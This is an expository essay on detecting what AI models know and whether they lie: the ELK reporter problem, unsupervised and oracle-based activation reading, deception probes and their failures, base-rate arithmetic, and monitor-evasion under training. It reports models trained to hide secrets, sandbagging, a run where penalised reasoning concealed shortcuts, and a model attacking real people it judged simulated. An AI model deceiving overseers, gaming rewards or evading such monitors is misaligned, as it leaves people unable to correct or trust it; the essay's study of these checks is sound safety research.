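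In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the difficulty with a story about a vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's view and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose videos look good to them.

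Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. But to predict that video, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations, so it has the information people need. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

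The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train it on simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

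| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | Yes |
| The camera shows a thief taking it | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief leaves a picture of it | Gone | In the vault | No |

Both reporters fit every label that people can supply. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator fits better, because it copies their mistakes.

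One proposed fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three of the others concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer disagrees with the operator's label, while the direct translator agrees with it.

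The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. But if the AI later exploits an effect in the camera's transistors that no human knows about, this reporter will still label the diamond safe.

Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to model a person's whole way of reasoning. However, that task stays the same size, while translation may keep getting harder as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones. Eventually the penalty would favour the human simulator. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward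 reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter that got every pair backwards would earn the same reward.

These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer the questions. They look for counterexamples because they want a method that works in the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave like the direct translator.

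### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and co-authors tried to do without labels. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a question, answers it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for each version. It then looks for a linear probe whose two probabilities, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", make this penalty small:

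(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Any yes-or-no feature of a question has this structure, not just truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. Its penalty would be exactly zero, although it ignores the answer to the question. Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), and found in experiments that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent, which could be the opinion of a character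 in the prompt.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a later method that groups similar activations and normalises each group before probing, so that distracting features stand out less. This helps against accidental distractions, but it doesn't separate what a model knows from what it predicts somebody else would believe. A human simulator would also pass the consistency test, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

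### Hiding answers that researchers already have

Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they know, as long as they withhold the answers used for testing. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and co-authors trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then checked whether probes trained in truthful contexts still found the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the two contexts, or 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

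This is evidence that something like direct translation can happen. But the case is favourable, because the same models had learned to give correct answers whenever Bob was absent, so computing correct answers was useful for part of their task.

Also in 2023, Burns and co-authors at OpenAI studied *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, compares three accuracies. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the score is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A strong model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would score 0.

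With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks, but much less when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers warned that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors, because those models learn from so much human writing. Calculating the 80% also requires correct labels, so nobody can use the measure on the questions where a monitor would be most valuable.

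### Models that describe another model's activations

Since then, researchers have trained language models to read activations and answer in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the target. They add the target's activations at placeholder positions in the copy's prompt and put a question after them. They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the target had received or which words came next in a text.

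The researchers then tested these oracles on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word had been planted, so the right answer was known, but the oracle's training had included no such models. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Training on easy questions therefore carried over to harder ones, but an auditor who relied on the oracle for the secret word would still be wrong about four times in five.

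An auditor would at least want to know which of an oracle's answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that were right 17% to 65% of the time on secret words. Asking an oracle how confident it was didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often each answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring a list of 20 possible words worked best, but an auditor must already know a lot about the secret to write that list.

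Torrielli and colleagues also used known answers to choose which layer to read for three of the oracles, picking the one where accuracy was highest. In one model, accuracy was 41% at three quarters of the depth but only 6% halfway through. Without known answers, an auditor might have picked the worse layer and never found out.

Training an oracle on the model it will monitor can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this on a group of secret-keeping models. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, even though probes could still find the word inside the oracle. Oracles trained on models with different secrets named it 71% of the time. A plausible explanation is that a concept present in every training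 example doesn't help distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. That would be a serious fault in a monitor whose target always has the same hidden goal.

**Descriptions without labels.** The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no labelled activations for their main training, because the reward depends on whether a second model can rebuild the activations from the description. But a false description can still help the second model rebuild the activations. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this directly by training a describer on deliberately false statements about texts before giving it the usual training. This describer ended up explaining 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal describer, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal describer's claims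 were plausible.

One likely reason is that both describers usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is the part of a description that matters most for rebuilding the activations. When the experimenters instead taught a describer to end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every text, so it took up space without helping to rebuild the activations. False statements can survive because they vary with the text in ways the second model can learn to use.

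In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked four describers that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the describers' claims. However, a separate model that read only the descriptions could correctly answer 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text. One text gave somebody's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A describer correctly conveyed that the text gave a real name, but supplied three different wrong names. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

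An auditor usually has to choose between two similar accounts, and the descriptions seem weakest in such cases. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructing model as the judge. The true description matched the activations better than a description of some other conversation in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing because there were just 35 comparisons. The judge even had an advantage over any human auditor, because it could compare each description with the real activations.

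Researchers can reduce the errors by checking claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could refute. This substantially improved accuracy on claims that the text could settle. But those are the easy cases, and a describer could become very reliable about them while still inventing claims about what the target intends.

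Bazzani and Mossing also tested harder claims with known answers. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language from only descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. In another test, the model saw 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. The experimenters removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused a wrong answer. Better inputs and longer training did little to help the model that wrote the descriptions detect when the mark had caused the error, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what Qwen3-8B would have answered without it.

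When the truth isn't observable, researchers can check whether a measurement changes in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They made test prompts more realistic, which should lower suspicion, and steered the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The descriptions generally changed as expected. This supports using the descriptions to compare two conditions, but it doesn't show that any particular description is true.

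### Yudkowsky and Christiano on labels for persons

Most of these tests rely on answers that somebody knows, such as a secret word or a writer's age. Christiano and colleagues also restrict ELK to questions with unambiguous answers. A complete solution to ELK therefore might not settle whether a computation is a person, even though it would reveal many facts about how the computation works.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what to do instead in comments on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. Christiano suggested giving the AI preferences about its own reasoning, so that it avoids thinking in ways people would object to. Suppose an AI tries to do whatever Yudkowsky would approve of after a thousand years of thought. It can quickly work out that he would object to a literal simulation of himself thinking for that long. A primitive understanding of his views is enough for the AI to avoid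 the worst cases, or at least to see that it should ask a human first.

Yudkowsky replied that even a good definition of a person will fail on the models an AI is most likely to choose. Suppose an AI has a million candidate models of Alice, 10,000 of which are persons, and the definition rules out 99% of those. Only 100 of the 990,100 remaining models are persons, so a random choice would be a person about once in 10,000 times. But the AI picks the most accurate model. If persons are the best predictors of persons, its choice will almost certainly be one of the 100, perhaps an ordinary simulation of Alice in an obfuscated form.

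This argument is sound if being a person makes a model more accurate. If a statistical model predicts Alice just as well, the AI has no reason to choose one of the 100. Looking up an entry was enough to track Carla's beliefs about her cup, but nobody has measured how much accuracy an AI would lose by predicting more complicated behaviour without detailed simulations.

Christiano also wanted an AI that looks for the thoughts it ought to think, rather than one that proposes computations freely and then filters them. It would use the same abilities to guide its thinking and to assess it. Such an AI could consider why it is running a computation as well as what the computation contains. If it is running a gravitational model to predict Alice, that purpose is a warning sign, even if the equations look harmless.

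This is a good answer to the gravitational loophole because it works without a definition of a person. It would also flag the harmless table of Alice's answers, though that false alarm is acceptable in a cautious test. But it would miss a person who arises for some other reason, such as a conscious component that manages memory. An AI that gets better at predicting Alice may also get better at recognising which of its computations resemble her thinking, but it wouldn't learn from this which resemblances matter morally.

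Christiano advised asking a human about doubtful cases or avoiding those computations, provided the total burden stays small. If an AI considers a billion computations and one in a thousand is doubtful, a human who spends a minute on each doubtful one needs nearly 17,000 hours. The AI would have to avoid most of the doubtful computations or ask about whole groups at once. It also has to notice that a case is doubtful, and Yudkowsky worries about persons that look like clear nonpersons.

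**Learning the definition safely.** Yudkowsky thought that an AI couldn't learn which thoughts are harmful without first having some of them. It could record much of what he says about consciousness and still not know how to apply it to programs. Christiano asked him to imagine the first AI that could predict his answers to questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" It would approve most of a useful computation and flag everything harmful. If that AI isn't itself harmful, then an AI can learn the definition without having harmful thoughts first. Yudkowsky answered that it might well be harmful, since learning to predict such answers "might easily involve simulating trillions of Eliezer-models".

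Christiano seems to be right about rough judgments. Language models can already explain why a brain emulation is a doubtful case and a spreadsheet isn't, and there is no sign that they simulate trillions of copies of Yudkowsky to do it. But the AI Christiano imagines has to flag every harmful computation, which is much harder. It also works from a description of X in ordinary language, so somebody has to supply an accurate one. "A simulation of moving bodies" is a true description of the gravitational model, but it leaves out Alice. Current methods for describing activations get most details wrong, so they can't yet supply the description this AI needs.

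Christiano's imagined AI is also a human simulator by design, because it predicts what a person would say. This is a failure in the diamond example, where the person lacks a fact that the predictor has. But when the question is about persons, what people are missing may not be a fact about the computation, so a prediction of human judgment may be the best label available. If people are wrong about consciousness, the AI will be wrong in the same way.

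### An experiment that needs an answer key

Where the true answer is known, researchers could settle much of the dispute by experiment. They would give an overseer less information than they have, train a reporter only on the overseer's labels, mistakes included, and then test it on cases where the overseer is confident and wrong. In those cases a direct translator would give the true answer and a human simulator would give the overseer's answer, so the results would show which one training had produced. The experiment should include things the target learned in ordinary training, because secrets planted by researchers may be unusually easy or hard to find. If reporters kept giving the true answer as the gap between overseer and target widened, that would be good evidence that weak labels can be enough to train a direct translator.

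Nobody has a complete set of correct answers about what counts as a person. Everyone agrees that living people do and that things like rocks and spreadsheets don't. The rules "is a person" and "has a biological brain" fit those examples equally well, but a monitor that learned the second rule would classify every simulation of Alice as not a person. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need a computer simulation that they knew to be a person, and they would have to create that person to run the test.

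## Whether probes stay accurate in new conditions

Even with a complete answer key, a probe would have to work on cases unlike those in the key, because a monitor has to judge targets that nobody has labelled. A high test score shows that the probe works on more cases of the same kind, but the probe may still fail on another topic, on a model that has been trained further, or on a model that detects signs of a test.

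Deception is the most studied example. A deception probe reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model is stating something it believes is false. Lying depends on a model's internal state, since two models can write the same sentence while only one of them is lying.

### A probe trained on two instructions

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained a linear probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the training examples came in pairs that shared a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale, and differed in which instruction the model received. The probe reads activations from points like "The blue whale is the...", before the text shows whether the statement is true. Because the statement's words are identical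 up to that point, the probe has to use whatever difference the instruction made inside the model.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) then tested the probe on several models, including one that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. This is impressive because insider trading has little in common with the facts about whales used earlier.

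But AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks cases, and a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive cases with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

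### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where models are pressured to lie about facts they know, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

To find out what makes a probe transfer well, researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the other three choices together for about 6%. The researchers then tried 57 pairs of instructions, some aimed at a particular kind of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best single pair raised the average score only to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose the pairs.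 On synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the original probe when the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, but a monitor's builders may not know it.

Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two classes in each dataset. However, some of these probes may have relied on incidental wording, as a probe for users' ages can.

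A probe can stay accurate on questions from a new test but fail on paraphrases of the original questions. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the models, probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9997, and still did so on questions from a different test. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the original questions, the score dropped to near chance. A control experiment showed that the training method itself strongly affects the activations, whatever the training data contains. A probe that compares a retrained model with the original could therefore detect the retraining instead of the dishonesty.

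### A score below chance

Jayabahu uses a simple game to show that a score like 0.374 doesn't necessarily mean the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
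| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. The bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in those conversations, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns to read, just as the labels in the diamond example can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer is wrong in every case.

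Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the secret bit.

Reversing the first probe would have worked in this model, but it wouldn't work in every model. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 without any reversal. Researchers need labelled conversations with rivals to know whether to reverse the score, and they don't have those labels when a new kind of deception appears.

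A probe's accuracy on honest cases doesn't show whether it will be accurate on other cases. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of its instructions. On one version, a probe trained for that version and a probe trained for another both classified every ally case correctly. On rival cases, the probe trained for that version scored 0.080, while the other scored 0.986.

The experiment has two limits. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, and it may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt, which contains the secret bit. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity explains the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found. But because of the ambiguity, a score below chance is not, by itself, evidence that the information is gone.

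### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests the prompt tells or pressures the model to lie. The more worrying case is a model that acquired a secret during training and denies it without being told to. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model treats the user as female. It uses feminine word forms when the user asks it to translate a sentence about themselves into French. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons privately that it does, then writes that it has no information.

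The researchers compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the 2025 design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
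| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the probe's ranking was still partly accurate on trained lies, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and at that threshold it did hardly better than guessing.

The 2025 design again did little better than guessing when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly however the lie arises. The probe read after "did you lie?" did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training the model to keep the secret weakened that probe.

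Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors in the study became more accurate on prompted lies as the models became more capable. Prompted lies may therefore be easier to detect in stronger models, but nobody has established that this holds for lies that come from training.

### More varied examples and larger probes

The probes in these studies are small and learn from narrow data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games and conversations in which a model misreports what a tool told it. In most of the deceptive transcripts, the model contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what the model believes. The researchers also trained larger probes, the largest of which is a small transformer that combines activations from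 six layers and many tokens. To use it, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The researchers first tested the probes on sabotage. AI agents received an ordinary task, and some also received instructions for a hidden side task. In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe detected the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. There, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps in the largest Qwen model than a text monitor did, using a fraction of the compute. But the researchers chose those thresholds using the test data itself, so they may not hold on other data. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers had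 used all their training data.

They then tried cases that no one could judge from the transcript, because the same denial was true of one model and false of another. They used seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

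Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the last model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when somebody merely asks. Once the conversation included an example of the model's bad mathematics, the score rose to 0.93. Their own model secretly promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users likewise might not "believe" in the goal. If so, the probe is right about each conversation, but an auditor who interviewed the model as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats businesses.

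A simpler method detected hidden goals about as well as the large probe. It used the model's own tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question about truthfulness, and had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### How far the results conflict

The clearest disagreement is between Cooney and colleagues, who found current detectors far from good enough for confident claims about a model's beliefs, and Hollinsworth and colleagues, who got much better results on the same kinds of model. Part of the gap arises because the earlier, near-chance figures of 0.50 and 0.52 are balanced accuracies at a fixed threshold, while the later figures are mostly AUROCs. On AUROC alone, results still improved, from 0.75 to a median of 0.908. More varied training data and larger probes are a plausible reason, although the two teams also selected their test cases differently.

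Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained on one pair of instructions can't detect every kind of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 kinds of data at once, including questions from one of the benchmarks on which the earlier probe had failed. Together, the findings suggest that probes generalise further as their training data becomes more varied, but they don't show whether any amount of variety would let a probe detect a kind of deception that nobody thought to include.

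### Labels that assume an intention

All these scores depend on labels, and deception is hard to label because it involves beliefs and intentions that nobody observes directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with examples. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The most dangerous AI deception would resemble the poker player's, but many test cases might be closer to the dog's. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation, for instance by making the listener openly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

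Role-play causes a second problem. A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may not intend to deceive anyone. The training pairs from 2025 start with the word "Pretend", so the probe may have learned to detect acting. This would fit reports that such probes flag fiction. Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. If the model comes to believe a false claim, it is being honest when it repeats that claim.

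Researchers have ways around these problems, but each has a limitation. Hollinsworth and colleagues ignore intention and detect statements that the model believes to be false, so their probes are not designed to catch a true statement chosen to mislead. Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning. They point out that this is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can include only models whose lies can be detected somehow. The hardest test for a probe would be a model that never revealed its belief in any setting, but nobody could label that model's statements as lies.

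### Models that suspect a test

Smith and colleagues' three problems would arise even if models never suspected they were being tested, but models increasingly do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published for its Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

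A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's written statements about its situation are therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

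A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a deception probe look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of the deceptive examples, because those scenarios are contrived, and in only 20% of the honest ones. A probe that detected only suspicion would have a balanced accuracy of 80%. In real use, if the model suspected nothing, the probe would never flag deception.

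UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than it expected. A probe's score on last year's models may therefore overstate how well it would work on this year's.

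### When almost every alarm is false

A probe that kept its accuracy in new conditions could still be hard to use, because real deception may be rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is real, and that a probe catches 95% of real cases with 1% false alarms. In a million cases:

- 100 are real, and the probe catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

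Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. This problem doesn't show up in test sets because usually about half of their cases are deceptive, and at that ratio 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

A second check with the same error rates would remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real cases that reach it and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. An alarm from both checks would then be right about 47% of the time, but the two checks together would miss ten real cases instead of five. A third independent check would raise the figure to about 99% and miss 14.

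The benefit of a second check depends on how independent its errors are from the first one's. If it repeated half of the first check's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and alarms raised by both checks would be correct less than 2% of the time. Two probes trained on the same examples and reading the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes. A probe and a monitor that reads the agent's actions are more likely to make different ones.

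When a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, as with a nonperson predicate, a developer would instead stop the computation if *either* check raised an alarm. Two independent checks would then miss one real case in 400, but false alarms would nearly double, to about 20,000 in a million.

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task. If it checks each of an agent's 100 steps with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that false alarms were a problem in their longer tasks until they asked a more specific question about hidden side tasks.

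In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be right. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because test labels contain errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong. If 0.74% of the examples labelled honest in a test set were actually dishonest, a perfect probe would flag them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%.

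### Training that changes the signal

In the results so far, the target was under no pressure to appear harmless. Hard cases were rare among randomly chosen programs, but trained models are not a random sample of programs, so hard cases may be more common among them. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor's reading a less reliable sign of the behaviour it is supposed to track.

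Google found an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and played no part in any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

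Anyone counting mentions would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The example concerns written reasoning, so it doesn't show that activations would change in the same way. But a probe can lose accuracy even when nobody trains against it. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC of probes, when tested outside their original subject, fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that made no use of the probes. A developer therefore has to retest a probe after each round of training, with labels that don't come from the probe.

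### A contest with a fixed threshold

Cooney and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team builds models that lie and another builds detectors. It could settle most of the dispute if the second team had to choose its probe, question and threshold before seeing any of the test models.

The first team would prepare the models in pairs, giving both models in a pair the same amount of training. Both would make the same denial, but it would be true for one and false for the other. Some models would lie because they were instructed to, some because they were trained on examples of lying, and some because they were rewarded for it. Several kinds of lie would be absent from the probe's training data. The team would confirm each hidden belief through tasks that depend on it, such as the French translation, so that the labels didn't rely on written reasoning alone. The lying and honest cases would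 have to look equally like tests to the models. Some of the models would also be trained further after the second team had finalized its probe. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, the contest would need about 30,000 independent honest cases with no false alarms.

If the probe's catch rate and false-alarm rate held for every kind of lie, accuracy on test sets would be good evidence of reliability. If the probe still ranked lies above honest answers but the rates shifted, developers would need labelled examples from each new condition to reset the threshold. If the probe failed on a new kind of lie that a probe trained on that kind could detect, the activations would contain the information, but a monitor could use it only after somebody had recognised and labelled such lies. The teams would then repeat the contest with increasingly strong models, keeping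 the probe's size fixed, to find out whether the result holds as the gap between monitor and target grows.
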